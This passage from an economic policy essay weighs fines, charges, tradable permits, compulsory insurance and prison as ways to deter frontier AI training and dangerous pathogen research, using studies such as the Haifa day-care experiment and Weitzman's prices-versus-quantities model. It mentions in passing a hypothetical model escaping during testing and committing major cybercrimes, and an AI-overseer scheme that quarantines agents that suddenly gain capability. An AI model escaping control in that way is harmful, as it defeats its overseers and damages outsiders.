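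| Player's choices | Winnings without a setback | Chance of a setback | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe in every round | 59 | 0% | 59 |
| Unsafe once | 110.4 | 10% | 99.4 |
| Unsafe in every round | 121.6 | 90% | 12.2 |

A single Unsafe round was enough to win the whole prize and carried only a 10 per cent risk, so playing Unsafe occasionally was a very good strategy, though playing it all the time was a terrible one. Players who were sure to lose could also play Unsafe without risk, because losers faced none. People who ignored the 90 per cent figure may therefore have understood the game quite well.

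A fine could avoid both problems if it applied in full to the first offence and to losers as well as winners. The expected penalty would still have to exceed the expected gain from breaking the rule. Suppose two companies are competing for profits of 100 billion dollars, and breaking the rule would raise one company's chance of winning from 50 to 80 per cent. The offence would be worth 30 billion dollars to that company, so an expected penalty of 5 billion would not stop it.

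If companies take risks because their rivals do, seeing the fine hold back a rival might also give a company less reason to break the rule. For the same reason, one competitor beyond the reach of the fine could make all the others more willing to risk being fined.

The experiment supports only limited conclusions. The prize of 100 units was worth two pounds, and the players could not leave the race, whereas a company can decide to make something else. Fernández Domingos and Han also kept the competition the same in every group, so they did not test how people would behave without a rival.

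### AI companies and their employees

The large AI companies are more like Harvard than a small university because they can find money when costs rise. But the money Harvard's donors gave to fill a funding gap paid for research. An investor who covers a company's fine gets no research for the money, and the company will owe another fine if it continues. AI companies would therefore probably cope less well than American stem-cell researchers did. The countries that restricted stem-cell research are a better guide, although the rewards for a stem-cell paper were much smaller than those for advances in AI.

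Relocation is also harder to predict for AI. The companies in Wilson's study could move work between states that share a currency, a language and a national government. An AI company that leaves the country may have to persuade hundreds of specialists to emigrate with their families. But it may not need to move them. Faivre and Cen warn that companies could respond to an AI tax by sending their computation offshore to the places with the lowest rates. If a fine applied only where the computers were, the staff could stay at home and train the model on machines in another country.

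Specialists may be easier to discourage than their employers. Fred Gage, who studied embryonic stem cells at the Salk Institute in California, said in The Scientist's *Bush and Science at Loggerheads* that "I'm limiting my effort in this field" because the federal rules took up time and resources. He had other work to do, as do most AI engineers, who could improve existing products instead of training more powerful models.

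Suppose an engineer earns a million dollars a year at a frontier developer and could earn 800,000 elsewhere. If the engineer cares only about money, an expected personal penalty of more than 200,000 dollars a year is enough to make them leave. The company would give up a share of a prize worth billions if it stopped the research, so deterring it takes a far larger penalty.

A company can offset a fine on an engineer by raising the engineer's pay. Giving 500 engineers an extra 200,000 dollars each would cost 100 million dollars a year, which is cheap if it keeps the company competitive. A personal fine would have to be too large for an employer to match, or come with a rule against reimbursing it.

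Laboratories that study pathogens usually have no such prize to share. Many depend on grants, and their staff may leave when funding becomes unreliable, as the study of funding gaps found. The same fine would probably reduce pathogen research more than frontier AI development.

### The missing evidence on large penalties

Most of these studies examined modest changes in cost or the loss of one funding source. None measured what happens when a government imposes a huge fine on research, and their results can't simply be scaled up to predict that.

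Wilson's figure of −2.5 shows why. If each extra 1 per cent of cost removed the same amount of research, a 40 per cent rise would end all research in a state. If each 1 per cent rise instead removed the same proportion of the remaining research, 43 per cent would survive. Both calculations fit the small cost changes Wilson studied almost equally well. Neither helps much in predicting the effect of a fine of a hundred times a project's budget, which might close the project or have no effect because the company expects never to pay.

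There is also little evidence about what happens when costs rise in many countries at once. Individual governments imposed the stem-cell and pathogen restrictions, so researchers elsewhere could continue. A better test would track individual scientists across borders after several countries introduced the same penalty, and would measure research output worldwide as well as in each country.

In their study of stem-cell laws, Vakili and colleagues put each country in one of two groups for the whole period, so a country that threatened scientists with prison could be grouped with one that mostly just expressed disapproval. Sorting countries by the penalty they threatened, and by whether anyone ever faced it, could begin to show whether harsher punishment kept more people out of the field.

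## Fines, taxes and bans: when a price is the right tool

Some of the countries that restricted stem-cell research made it a crime, which did more than raise its cost. A scientist who would pay $50,000 for a permit might refuse to break the law, even if the fine were the same amount.

In *Prices and Sanctions* (1984), the legal scholar Robert Cooter defined a price as the cost of doing something permitted and a sanction as a punishment for doing something forbidden. The website Living Economics illustrates the difference with two traffic offences. Many drivers regard a parking fine as the price of a convenient space, but a fine for drunk driving as punishment for something nobody should do.

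The distinction between a price and a sanction affects how large the payment should be. A price should match the harm, so that people go ahead only when they gain more than others lose. If smoke from a bonfire does 20 dollars of damage to the neighbours' laundry, a 20-dollar charge lets the gardener decide whether the fire is worth it. A sanction should exceed anything the offender could gain, because it is meant to prevent the offence altogether. Hanson would base fines on the estimated social harm, so they would work much like prices, while Extinction Bounties proposes sanctions.

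A government that sets a price on an act has to know how much harm the act does. For frontier AI, any estimate of that harm is close to guesswork, and Faivre and Cen call the probability and expected harm of a catastrophe "inherently speculative". The government doesn't need this estimate to set a sanction, but it has to decide exactly what to forbid.

### Late parents in Haifa

A government may intend a fine as a sanction but end up charging a price. *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, over 20 weeks in 1998. The centres closed at 4 p.m., and a teacher had to stay with any child whose parent came late.

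For four weeks the researchers only counted late pickups. Then six of the centres, chosen at random, announced a fine of 10 shekels (about 2.70 dollars) for each child whose parents came at least ten minutes late. The other four carried on as before. At the start of the seventeenth week, the six centres dropped the fine. The table gives the average number of late pickups per centre each week.

| Period | Six centres with the fine | Four centres without it |
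|---|---|---|
| Before the fine (weeks 1–4) | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| During the fine (weeks 5–16) | 16.4 | 9.2 |
| After the fine (weeks 17–20) | 18.7 | 8.3 |

Late pickups doubled under the fine and stayed high after it ended.

The ten-shekel fine for late parents was low. A babysitter would have charged about that much for half an hour, and the fine for driving through a red light was 1,000 shekels. The lateness fine was also a flat rate, so a parent who was already ten minutes late paid nothing more for being another twenty minutes late.

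Gneezy and Rustichini offered two main explanations and could not choose between them. Parents may have felt guilty about imposing on a teacher's kindness, and stopped feeling guilty once they were paying for a service. Or they may have feared that the centre would expel a child whose parents were often late, and concluded from the small fine that nothing worse would happen. The second explanation accounts more easily for the last four weeks, since parents who had learned that a centre was lenient had no reason to change their minds.

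The researchers accepted that a large enough fine would have worked. The effect may also be uncommon. In later surveys about the same situation, people said a fine would make them more punctual, though they might not behave as they predicted.

### A laboratory that can afford the fine

A rich laboratory could treat a fine as the parents did. Suppose a company expects to make 5 billion dollars from a new model, and the fine for training it is 50 million. The fine would take 1 per cent of the profit, and the company could budget for it as an ordinary expense. The directors might even be relieved if they had feared that the government would close the company. Faivre and Cen worry that companies may similarly take a tax as moral permission to continue. They think this matters most when no payment can undo the harm, as with unsafe AI development.

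In Gneezy and Rustichini's mathematical model, parents don't know whether the owner of the centre is mild and can only charge a fine, or severe and can expel the child. They limit their lateness as long as they think the owner might be severe. This suggests that a centre could remedy the problem by charging 10 shekels for a late pickup and expelling the child after the third, so that parents would know the fine wasn't the worst that could happen.

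A government can do the same by combining the fine with a stop order, which requires the laboratory to end the project whether or not it has paid. If the laboratory carries on, the authorities can seize its computers or prosecute its directors. Charging the fine for each day of work would also help, because the laboratory would no longer pay a flat rate. At 50 million dollars a day, a training run of 100 days would cost 5 billion dollars in fines and wipe out the company's profit.

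A daily fine is still a price, and a company that expected to make 20 billion dollars would pay it. Only the stop order prevents the company from paying to continue. But officials have to discover a project before they can stop it, and by then the model may be finished. The fine is still useful because it gives the laboratory a reason not to start in secret.

### Charging for research or limiting it

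A government that wants to allow some research can charge for each project or limit the number of projects. Martin Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) is the standard comparison of these methods.

If the government knows all the costs and benefits, charging for projects and limiting their number give the same result. The best number of projects is the one at which another project would do as much harm as good, and the government can either order that number or set the charge that leads to it. The methods differ when the government is unsure how much firms would lose by holding back. It then doesn't know how many projects will go ahead under a charge, whereas a limit fixes the number but leaves the cost uncertain.

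Suppose AI companies are planning next year's large training runs. In a quiet year, the most valuable run is worth 75 million dollars, the next 65 million, and so on in steps of 10 million. In a boom year, each run is worth 40 million more. The two are equally likely, and the government must choose its rule in advance. It can allow five runs, or charge 50 million dollars a run, which would lead companies to do three in a quiet year and seven in a boom.

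Which rule is better depends on the harm to outsiders. In the table's "steady harm" column, every run does 50 million dollars of harm. In the "threshold" column, the first five runs do 20 million each, but every further run does 500 million. The figures are the average value of the runs minus the harm, in millions of dollars a year. They leave out the charge, which only moves money from companies to the government.

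| Rule | Steady harm | Threshold after five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Charge of 50 million per run | 145 | −185 |
| Charge of 70 million per run | 125 | 215 |
| Limit of five runs | 125 | 275 |

When the harm is steady, the charge of 50 million works best because companies do more runs in a boom year, when runs are worth more. When there is a threshold, the same charge allows two extra runs in a boom year, which do a billion dollars of harm. A charge of 70 million prevents those runs, but companies then do only one run in a quiet year.

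Weitzman (2018), in *Prices or Quantities Dominate Banking and Borrowing*, restated the general rule. A limit is better if the harm from each extra project rises faster than the value of each extra project falls. If both change at a constant rate, the average advantage of the charge is

advantage = σ² × (c − b) ÷ 2c²

where b is how fast the harm rises, c is how fast the value falls, and σ is the standard deviation of the value, which measures the government's uncertainty. In the steady case b is 0, c is 10 and σ is 20, so the advantage is 20 million dollars, the difference between 145 and 125 in the table. If b were larger than c, the advantage would be negative and the limit would be better.

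Weitzman's 1974 article describes the extreme case of an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of flights. Ordering the planes is the better choice even though it wastes some money, because if officials offered a price instead, too few airlines might respond, and that would be disastrous.

Some pathogen research resembles the rescue. A virus dies out if each patient infects fewer than one other person on average, but it can spread around the world if the average is above one. A small change to the virus could therefore make an enormous difference to the harm it causes.

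Dangerous AI may also have a threshold, but nobody knows where it is, which weakens the case for a limit. Suppose one of the next 100 training runs will cause a catastrophe, and each is equally likely to do so. Every run then adds the same 1 per cent risk, so in theory a charge is better than a limit. But if the catastrophe would cost 100 trillion dollars, the correct charge is a trillion dollars a run. No company would pay that, so the charge would amount to a ban.

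Weitzman noted that a charge is at a disadvantage when officials can cheaply check whether somebody has met a standard but can't easily measure the exact amount of an activity. An inspector may establish that a laboratory did a forbidden experiment, but would struggle to measure how much danger it created.

Countries could reasonably choose different methods. Weitzman (2019) argues in *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions* that when several governments regulate the same problem, each does best to apply the rule for choosing between a charge and a limit to its own costs and benefits. A country with 1 per cent of the world's population might count only 1 per cent of the harm. The harm it counts would then rise a hundred times more slowly than the harm to the whole world, so it may prefer a charge even when a limit would be better for the world.

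A limit still needs a penalty for exceeding it, and a fine can serve as that penalty. If the government allows five training runs, a fine for the sixth is a sanction. If it allows none, as a US bill proposes for superintelligence, the fine applies to the first. The government can also charge for each of the first five runs and impose a sanction for any more. Extinction Bounties' *Compare and Contrast* similarly suggests using licences to set the rules and fines to enforce them.

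### What a ban would lose

Dangerous research can also save lives. An experiment on a virus might show which mutations doctors should watch for. A ban would prevent all such benefits. A charge lets a project continue if its backers value it enough to pay, so the most valuable work should continue.

However, what people will pay is a poor guide to what the public gains. If the charge is 10 million dollars, a company with a popular chatbot can afford it, while a university virologist working on a vaccine for poor countries probably can't. The government could give the virologist a grant to cover the charge, but then officials would have to choose the worthwhile projects, which the charge was supposed to make unnecessary.

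In AI, the most valuable projects may also be the most dangerous, because a model that is better at designing medicines may be better at designing poisons. A flat charge on every model would then stop the weaker ones and leave the ones that cause the most concern.

The right tool depends largely on whether a regulator can tell the harmful project from the useful ones. Suppose ten projects are worth 100 million dollars each, and one of them would also do 20 billion dollars of harm. If the regulator can identify that project, it can ban it and keep the 900 million dollars of benefits from the other nine. If all ten look the same, the expected harm is 2 billion dollars per project. A charge of that size would stop all ten, just as a ban would, and a charge of 50 million dollars would stop none.

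In this example, an audit that found the harmful project would be worth up to 900 million dollars. But if that project would do only 500 million dollars of harm, the regulator should let all ten go ahead even without an audit, because together they are worth a billion.

A regulator can learn much about a pathogen experiment from its written plan. AI is harder to assess in advance, because developers discover some of a model's abilities only after training it. The regulator may have to rely on a rough measure of danger, such as the amount of computation used in training. Faivre and Cen warn that limits based on such measures are brittle, since companies can reorganise their work to stay just below them.

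### Taxes, permits and audits for AI

Most recent proposals for AI taxes are not meant to prevent a catastrophe. Faivre and Cen report that Virginia's lawmakers approved a tax on data centres' electricity use, and that Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill for a one-time tax on large AI companies to start a public wealth fund. Neither tax separates dangerous training runs from safe ones. A tax on unusually high profits has the same weakness, and Extinction Bounties adds that it takes effect only after the profits arrive. Faivre and Cen suggest that if a model is dangerous simply because it exists, a tax should fall on its production instead of its customers.

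*AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) proposes tradable permits. Each large AI company would receive an annual allowance of computing for running its models. It could sell what it didn't need or save it for later, and would face harsh penalties for using more than it held. The allowances would be free to give companies less reason to move abroad.

A company can sell any allowance it doesn't use, so each computation costs it the price of the allowance as well as the electricity and equipment. In a simple version of Bornstein and Bedi's model, a company halves its computing if an allowance sells for three times the ordinary cost of the computation.

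Bornstein and Bedi aim to reduce emissions and help smaller companies compete. They leave training out of their proposed cap because they fear that limiting all computing would be "detrimental to state-of-the-art research". Anyone who thinks that research is the danger would have to cap training.

If the danger comes from a model's size, letting companies trade permits might make things worse. Ten companies with permits for one small model each could sell them to an eleventh, which could use them to train a single model on ten times as much computing. *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities* argues that fixed limits may be more efficient than tradable ones if the regulated goods are not perfect substitutes. One giant model would not be a good substitute for ten small ones in this case.

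*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, proposes a controlled market in which AI agents trade services with one another, with charges for some problems and hard limits for others. An agent that fills a shared database with repetitive material would pay a higher fee. Before taking on a high-stakes task, an agent would put down a deposit and lose it if an independent AI overseer found malice or negligence. But if a group of agents suddenly became much more capable, the system would quarantine them and restrict their computing.

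*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) compares audits and fines with subsidies. In the paper's model, one company supplies AI to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. The agencies lose money when the AI gives bad advice, so they have a reason to pay for safety training. The supplier may still do too little of this training, because the fees it negotiates give it only part of what its customers gain.

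When the agencies do some safety training of their own, the total amount of training in the model is

safety training = (β × b × A ÷ λ)^(1/(1 + β))

Here b measures how much accidents cost, λ is the price of a unit of safety training, A is how strongly a business's profit depends on its costs, and β is how readily training reduces accidents. Fines for accidents raise b, and subsidies lower λ. Doubling b therefore has the same effect on safety as halving λ, and if β is 1, either increases training by 41 per cent.

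Tsoy found that audits and fines reduce profits and might slow the adoption of AI, while subsidies increase both safety and profits but cost public money. Lower profits are an advantage for anyone who wants to slow frontier development. A subsidy could make today's products safer but also give companies more money to build the next model.

The results apply less well to dangerous research, because Tsoy left out catastrophic risks and studied smaller failures such as offensive replies. Tsoy also assumed perfect enforcement, with proper audits and fines large enough to make every company comply. This assumption probably overstates how well fines work more than it does for subsidies, because a company that wants a subsidy will show the government its safety work, while a company that is breaking the rules will try to hide it.

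## How large a fine must be, and who could pay it

In Tsoy's model, fines are large enough to make every company comply. The size required depends on whether the fine is a price, which equals the harm, or a sanction, which exceeds the offender's gain.

### Two ways to set a fine

Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, assume that people break a rule only if they gain more from it than the expected penalty. If h is the harm and p is the chance of having to pay, the fine that makes offenders bear the harm is

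fine = h ÷ p

Jeremy Bentham proposed this rule in the eighteenth century, and Becker took it up in 1968. If a factory could do 1,000 dollars of damage by dumping its waste, and has one chance in four of having to pay for it, the fine should be 4,000 dollars, so that the expected fine equals the damage. The factory will then dump the waste only if proper disposal would cost more than 1,000 dollars.

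Hanson's version in *Bounty Hunter Blackmail* adds the cost of enforcement. If investigators and courts spend c on each conviction, the fine becomes

fine = h ÷ p + c

Catching the factory might cost 500 dollars, which would bring the fine to 4,500.

The other standard leaves the harm out. To deter an offender who gains g, the state needs

fine > g ÷ p

The table applies both standards to a company that would make an extra 3 billion dollars from a forbidden training run, and to one of the 500 engineers working on it, who would earn 200,000 dollars less elsewhere. The run's expected harm is 6 billion dollars, each engineer is responsible for an equal share of it, and the chance of having to pay the fine is 30 per cent. Enforcement costs are small enough to ignore here.

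| | Company | One engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from the offence | 3 billion | 200,000 |
| Share of the harm | 6 billion | 12 million |
| Fine that matches the harm | 20 billion | 40 million |
| Fine needed to deter | over 10 billion | over 667,000 |

The fine that matches the harm is twice the fine needed to deter the company. It is 60 times the fine needed to deter the engineer, because one person earns very little from the project compared with the damage it could do. A fine that matches the harm can also be too low to deter. If the run's expected harm were only 1.5 billion dollars, the matching fine would be 5 billion, and the company would risk the fine and continue.

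Polinsky and Shavell would normally accept that result because they count the offender's gain as a benefit to society. They add that if such gains should not count, the state would want more, perhaps complete, deterrence. Anyone who wants to stop frontier development altogether has to hold that the gains should not count.

Both fines can be smaller if offenders are more likely to have to pay, which is one reason to reward informers. Becker pointed out that the state can save money by instead raising the fine and catching fewer offenders. A 3 per cent chance of a 100-billion-dollar fine has the same expected penalty as a 30 per cent chance of a 10-billion-dollar fine, and requires far fewer investigators. But Polinsky and Shavell cite research suggesting that juries may hesitate to convict when the penalty is extreme, and that offenders may try harder to hide. If doubling the fine halves the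 chance of a conviction, the expected penalty stays the same.

### Ten dollars from everyone on Earth

Extinction Bounties tries the harm standard first. American agencies value a life at roughly 7 to 14 million dollars when they decide how much to spend on safety, and the site rounds this to 10 million. With 8.2 billion people alive, an act that has one chance in a million of killing everybody does expected harm of

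10 million × 8.2 billion ÷ 1 million = 82 billion dollars

If the chance is one in a thousand, the harm is 82 trillion dollars. Neither figure puts any value on future generations.

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) uses the same value of a life, which implies that an American should be willing to pay 100,000 dollars to avoid a 1 per cent risk of death. That is more than the United States produces per person in a year. By the same reasoning, avoiding a one-in-a-million risk is worth 10 dollars per person, and the 82 billion dollars is that amount added up over everyone on Earth.

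Ten million dollars is an American figure, though, and people in poorer countries can't spend as much on safety. With a world average of 2 million dollars a life, the harm would be 16 billion dollars. The probability is a much bigger problem, because nobody can measure it for a single training run. Jones cites a survey in which the median AI researcher put the existential risk from AI at 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question. If 1,000 training runs shared a 5 per cent risk equally, each would cause about 4 trillion dollars of expected harm at 10 million dollars a life.

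The fine would have to be larger than the 82 billion dollars of harm, because the offender might never have to pay it. With a 30 per cent chance of having to pay, the fine would be 273 billion dollars.

Extinction Bounties concludes that such sums are too large to impose even on companies, and suggests a fine of around 1 million dollars per person instead, because a fine only has to make another career look better. Its example is a teenager who has won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad and is choosing a career. Such a person would be unlikely to pick a job that could bring a million-dollar fine whenever somebody reported it. People also need years of study to reach frontier research, so, unlike someone who throws a punch in a bar, they have plenty of time to think about the penalty.

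This replaces the harm standard with the deterrence standard. The change is reasonable, but it means the 82 billion figure no longer supports the fine. Whether a million dollars is enough depends on what researchers would give up by leaving.

### Would a million dollars be enough?

With a 30 per cent chance of having to pay, a fine of 1 million dollars has an expected penalty of 300,000 dollars. That would deter an engineer who would lose 200,000 dollars by changing jobs, but not one who would lose 500,000. Because the difference in pay between the two jobs is what matters, even somebody who earns 3 million dollars at a frontier developer is easy to deter if they could earn 2.9 million improving existing products.

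The fine would have to be much larger for the best-paid researchers. In June 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of 100 million dollars. If a researcher had to do four years of forbidden work to keep such a bonus, it would be worth 25 million dollars a year, and the fine would have to exceed 83 million dollars a year. Very few people get such offers, but they may be the ones a project needs most.

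People also do this work for reasons other than money. Some expect AI to cure diseases, and some think a careful company should develop it before a careless one does. If an engineer has 200,000 dollars in salary at stake and would give up another 500,000 dollars in pay for such a reason, staying is worth 700,000 dollars to them, and the fine would have to exceed 2.3 million dollars. Such beliefs raise the necessary fine without giving people more money to pay it. Someone who thinks millions of people would die if the work stopped might accept bankruptcy to continue it.

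So the claim that researchers have good alternatives is probably right about most engineers and wrong about some of the people who lead them.

### When the offender runs out of money

A court can't collect more than an offender has, however large a payment it orders. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000 who causes an accident and owes $100,000, which is no worse for that person than owing $30,000. An electricity company with assets of $100 million might likewise build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, because the company can lose only the $100 million.

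If w is the offender's wealth, the expected penalty is really

expected penalty = p × (the fine or w, whichever is smaller)

Suppose the company in the table has assets of 4 billion dollars. A 30 per cent chance of losing everything is an expected penalty of 1.2 billion, and the company hopes to gain 3 billion, so it will go ahead whether the fine is 10 billion or 10 trillion. Even if the state could seize the profit as well, the expected penalty would be only 2.1 billion.

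This seriously limits premise 6, that the state can raise the fine until research slows. Once the fine exceeds everything the offender owns, raising it further adds no deterrence. The state then needs another kind of punishment or a better chance of catching offenders. In this case, that chance would have to exceed 75 per cent, or 43 per cent if the state could also take the profit.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) cites studies of environmental damage that found strong signs of the problem. It also considers which AI developers a liability of 20 billion dollars would bankrupt. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon would survive, since each has net assets in the hundreds of billions, but smaller companies such as Mistral and Cohere probably would not. It was unclear whether OpenAI and Anthropic would survive, because they might have been able to raise the money from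 investors.

Those finances are from 2025, when OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenues were growing very quickly, so both may be able to pay more now. A fine may be harder to survive than an accident that costs the same, though. Investors might rescue a company after an accident if its business is still valuable, but they have less reason to if the state has just stopped its main project.

A penalty that comes after a catastrophe is weaker still. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated 16 trillion dollars (Oxford Law Blogs, 2025). If the company's training run had a 1 per cent chance of doing that much damage, the expected harm would be 160 billion dollars. But the company could lose no more than its 4 billion, so its expected loss would be 40 million, even if the damage were twice as large. If the catastrophe killed everyone, there would be no court to impose a penalty. The directors presumably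 don't want to die, but the threat of a fine gives them no further reason to avoid such a catastrophe.

### Fining the training run

Every training run breaks the rule, so a company can be fined for the run itself, without waiting for the one in a hundred that would lead to the catastrophe. With a 30 per cent chance of conviction, the company's expected loss rises from 40 million dollars to 1.2 billion, although its assets are the same.

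A clear rule also makes fines a better deterrent for those with few assets. Shavell showed that the judgment-proof problem is milder when people who take proper care owe nothing than when they must pay for every accident they cause. Proper care then removes the penalty entirely instead of only making it less likely. A ban on large training runs works the same way, because a company that obeys it owes no fine.

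But 1.2 billion is still less than the 3 billion the company hopes to gain, so a fine alone won't stop a company with so little to lose.

### Compulsory insurance

An insurer can pay for harm that the person who caused it could not afford. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, considers a person with 100,000 dollars who has a 1 per cent chance of doing 1 million dollars of harm. Without insurance, that person expects to lose 1,000 dollars, a tenth of the expected harm. If the law requires 500,000 dollars of cover, a fair premium is 5,000 dollars, which the person must pay whether or not the accident happens.

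Insurers can also reward care through the premium. A precaution that cuts the chance of an accident from 1 per cent to 0.9 per cent saves an uninsured person 100 dollars on average, but it takes 500 dollars off an insured person's premium if the insurer can see the precaution. If the insurer can't see it, insurance may do more harm than good. In Shavell's earlier paper, an electricity company worth 200 million dollars has to carry a billion dollars of cover for its nuclear plant. Unless the insurer can tell how well the company trains its operators, the company has little reason to train them, because the insurer will pay for an accident.

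A government could instead require everyone in a dangerous business to own a minimum amount of assets. This doesn't weaken anyone's reasons to be careful, but it keeps out people who could pay for the average harm but not the worst case. Shavell regards that exclusion as a drawback, though it may be an advantage for a government that wants less of the research anyway.

People with little to lose won't usually insure themselves voluntarily. If someone with 30,000 dollars bought 100,000 dollars of cover, 70 per cent of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on the victims. Extinction Bounties' *What if someone cannot pay an extinction bounty they are guilty for?* finds no decisive argument for making insurance compulsory, partly because conscientious researchers would probably buy it anyway. But if a researcher has 500,000 dollars and faces a fine of 10 million, 95 per cent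 of the premium would cover money that no court could collect. The site also proposes jailing people who can't pay, which would give researchers a much better reason to insure.

The premium would depend on the job. If the fine is 10 million dollars and an insurer thinks an engineer has a 1 per cent chance of having to pay it in any year, the premium is 100,000 dollars a year plus the insurer's own costs. A colleague who maintains existing products might have a 1 in 10,000 chance and would pay about 1,000 dollars. Taking the dangerous job would amount to a pay cut of about 99,000 dollars a year, even if nobody ever caught the engineer.

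Extinction Bounties' *The Forward* tells a story about how this might work. An insurer asks a scientist for a quarter of her pay because it has seen evidence of shoddy building work at her new employer. It also wants the power to shut down the company's fermenter remotely. The essay predicts that insurers would demand live monitoring of equipment and records of who used it. Honest clients would share their records to get a lower premium, so those who refused would increasingly be people with something to hide, and insurers would charge them more.

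The essay's real-world example is aviation. It says insurers refuse to cover airlines that don't meet strict maintenance and training standards, and it gives insurers part of the credit for flight recorders and weather radar. The comparison is encouraging, but airlines share their insurers' interest in avoiding crashes, whereas a company that trains a forbidden model wants to finish it.

The fictional insurer isn't much of an enforcer either. It keeps its evidence in a vault, and after the employer goes bankrupt, it is rumoured to have sold the evidence to the founder at a profit. An insurer wants to avoid paying claims, and exposing a client's offence is usually a bad way to do that.

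### Who would insure a deliberate offence?

Training a frontier model is a deliberate act, so insurance may not cover a fine for it. Trout writes that people can't buy insurance against their own intentional attacks, and that "Insurers will never replace the police." Shavell notes that an insurance contract may be void if it covers conduct that goes against public policy.

Extinction Bounties' *But Who Would Insure a Criminal?* replies that insurers would protect honest clients from ruinous accusations and rare accidents, while dishonest ones would face premiums they couldn't afford. That is plausible, but it means insurance would cover people who broke the rule by mistake and not those who broke it on purpose, who are the main reason for having the fine.

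The law could force insurers to pay for deliberate offences too, and let them recover what they can from the client. An insurer with 10 million dollars at stake would watch its clients closely. But a client with 500,000 dollars could still lose no more than that, and the state would have collected its fine from a company whose only fault was misjudging the client. Hanson would address this by letting insurers and their clients choose the punishment. An engineer might agree in advance to go to prison if convicted, in return for a lower premium.

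Insurers might also refuse to cover frontier developers on any terms. If the law prohibited uninsured work, that refusal would amount to a ban imposed by insurers instead of legislators.

### Would insurers make developers safer?

Trout's December 2025 paper is about accidents, not fines for forbidden research. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company and is fairly optimistic about insurance, but expects it to reduce harm only if the insurer's monitoring and research prevent more accidents than the cover encourages.

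In frontier AI, Trout thinks insurance is most promising for large accidents that hurt outsiders, such as a model escaping during testing and committing major cybercrimes. Developers have reasons to prepare too little for these accidents: safety research costs money upfront, rivals benefit from the results, companies are racing for customers, and many founders are overconfident. One developer's disaster would also damage the others' reputations. A single insurer covering several developers could fund research they all need, much as American car insurers jointly fund an institute that tests how well cars protect people in crashes.

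Trout doesn't expect this to happen by itself. Existing policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts, radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, and they limit what the insurer pays on each claim. The paper recommends a law that requires cover for catastrophes only. Ideally, the developers would own the insurer together, and none could meet the requirement through its own insurance subsidiary.

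Companies can also buy only a limited amount of insurance, at most about 20 billion dollars in total by Trout's estimate. That would cover the 10-billion-dollar fine that would deter the company in the table, but not the 273-billion-dollar fine for a one-in-a-million risk of extinction. Trout thinks insurers could do little about the risk that a catastrophe would bankrupt the biggest developers, because their assets are so much larger than any policy, but that insurers should help with smaller developers.

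All this rests on theory and examples from other industries, and Trout did not try to measure how large the effect would be. Insurers could also make a developer safer without slowing it down, since a developer that avoids accidents may be able to start its next model sooner.

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes compulsory government insurance for risks that private insurers won't cover. Developers would pay a fee that depended on the size of the risk. Officials would estimate the risk by surveying experts, including the developers, using a scoring method that rewards honest answers. Nobody could make a claim after human extinction, so the fee for that risk would effectively be a tax. By the figures in *Extinction Bounties*, the fee for a one-in-a-million risk of extinction would be 82 billion dollars, so it is again unclear who could pay.

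Compulsory insurance may suit pathogen research better. The Global Priorities Project's *Requiring liability insurance for dual-use research with potentially catastrophic consequences* recommends it for laboratories that work on potential pandemic viruses. A 2001 outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease cost 8 billion pounds, and in 2007 the virus escaped from a British laboratory. The proposal would cap the required cover, perhaps at billions of dollars, so that insurers would be willing to sell it. Laboratories would be liable only for simple, direct consequences, such as the release of a virus they had made. A scientist who published instructions for making a virus more contagious would probably owe nothing if a stranger followed them. The premium would therefore encourage better safety equipment but do much less to discourage the discovery of such methods.

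Oxford Law Blogs describes making frontier developers jointly liable for catastrophic damages that one of them can't pay, which would raise more money without an insurer. If the same rule applied to fines, and a 10-billion-dollar fine bankrupted a company with 4 billion, its rivals would owe the other 6 billion. The offender would still lose only 4 billion, so any extra deterrence would have to come from the rivals, who would have a strong reason to monitor each other.

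### Personal fines and prison

Fining individuals partly avoids this problem, because people often gain less from an offence, relative to their wealth, than their company does. Deterring the engineer in the table would take a fine of 667,000 dollars, which a well-paid person may be able to pay. Deterring a director whose shares would rise by 50 million dollars would take a fine of 167 million dollars, and the director may own that much.

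Fining the staff hardly affects the company, since it could reimburse them unless the law prevented it. Shavell suggests extending liability to others who have money and some control over the offender, including shareholders. This would matter most if a rich parent company did its dangerous research through a subsidiary that owned almost nothing.

Extinction Bounties proposes jail for those who still can't pay. Polinsky and Shavell agree that the state should take all the money it can before using prison, because prison is the more expensive punishment.

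Deterring the idealistic engineer would take a fine of 2.3 million dollars. If the engineer owns only 1 million, a prison sentence has to deter as much as the missing 1.3 million would. If the engineer would pay 500,000 dollars to avoid each year in prison, that sentence would be about 2.6 years. If the state raised the chance of conviction to 60 per cent, the total penalty needed would fall to about 1.2 million dollars, and a fine of 1 million plus about five months in prison would be enough.

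The threat of prison costs little if it works, because people who obey the rule are never imprisoned. It can deter directors and engineers who have hidden their money or never had any. But a company can't be imprisoned, and the threat may not stop someone who is willing to be a martyr. Extinction Bounties adds that prisoners could work remotely to pay off their fines. People convicted of building forbidden AI systems would need close supervision while doing so.

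### Making companies pay for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes a different way to deal with defendants too bankrupt to pay. Courts can't collect damages after the worst catastrophes, so Weil would have them impose punitive damages earlier, on developers whose systems cause smaller accidents of a similar kind. Punitive damages are added to the compensation for victims.

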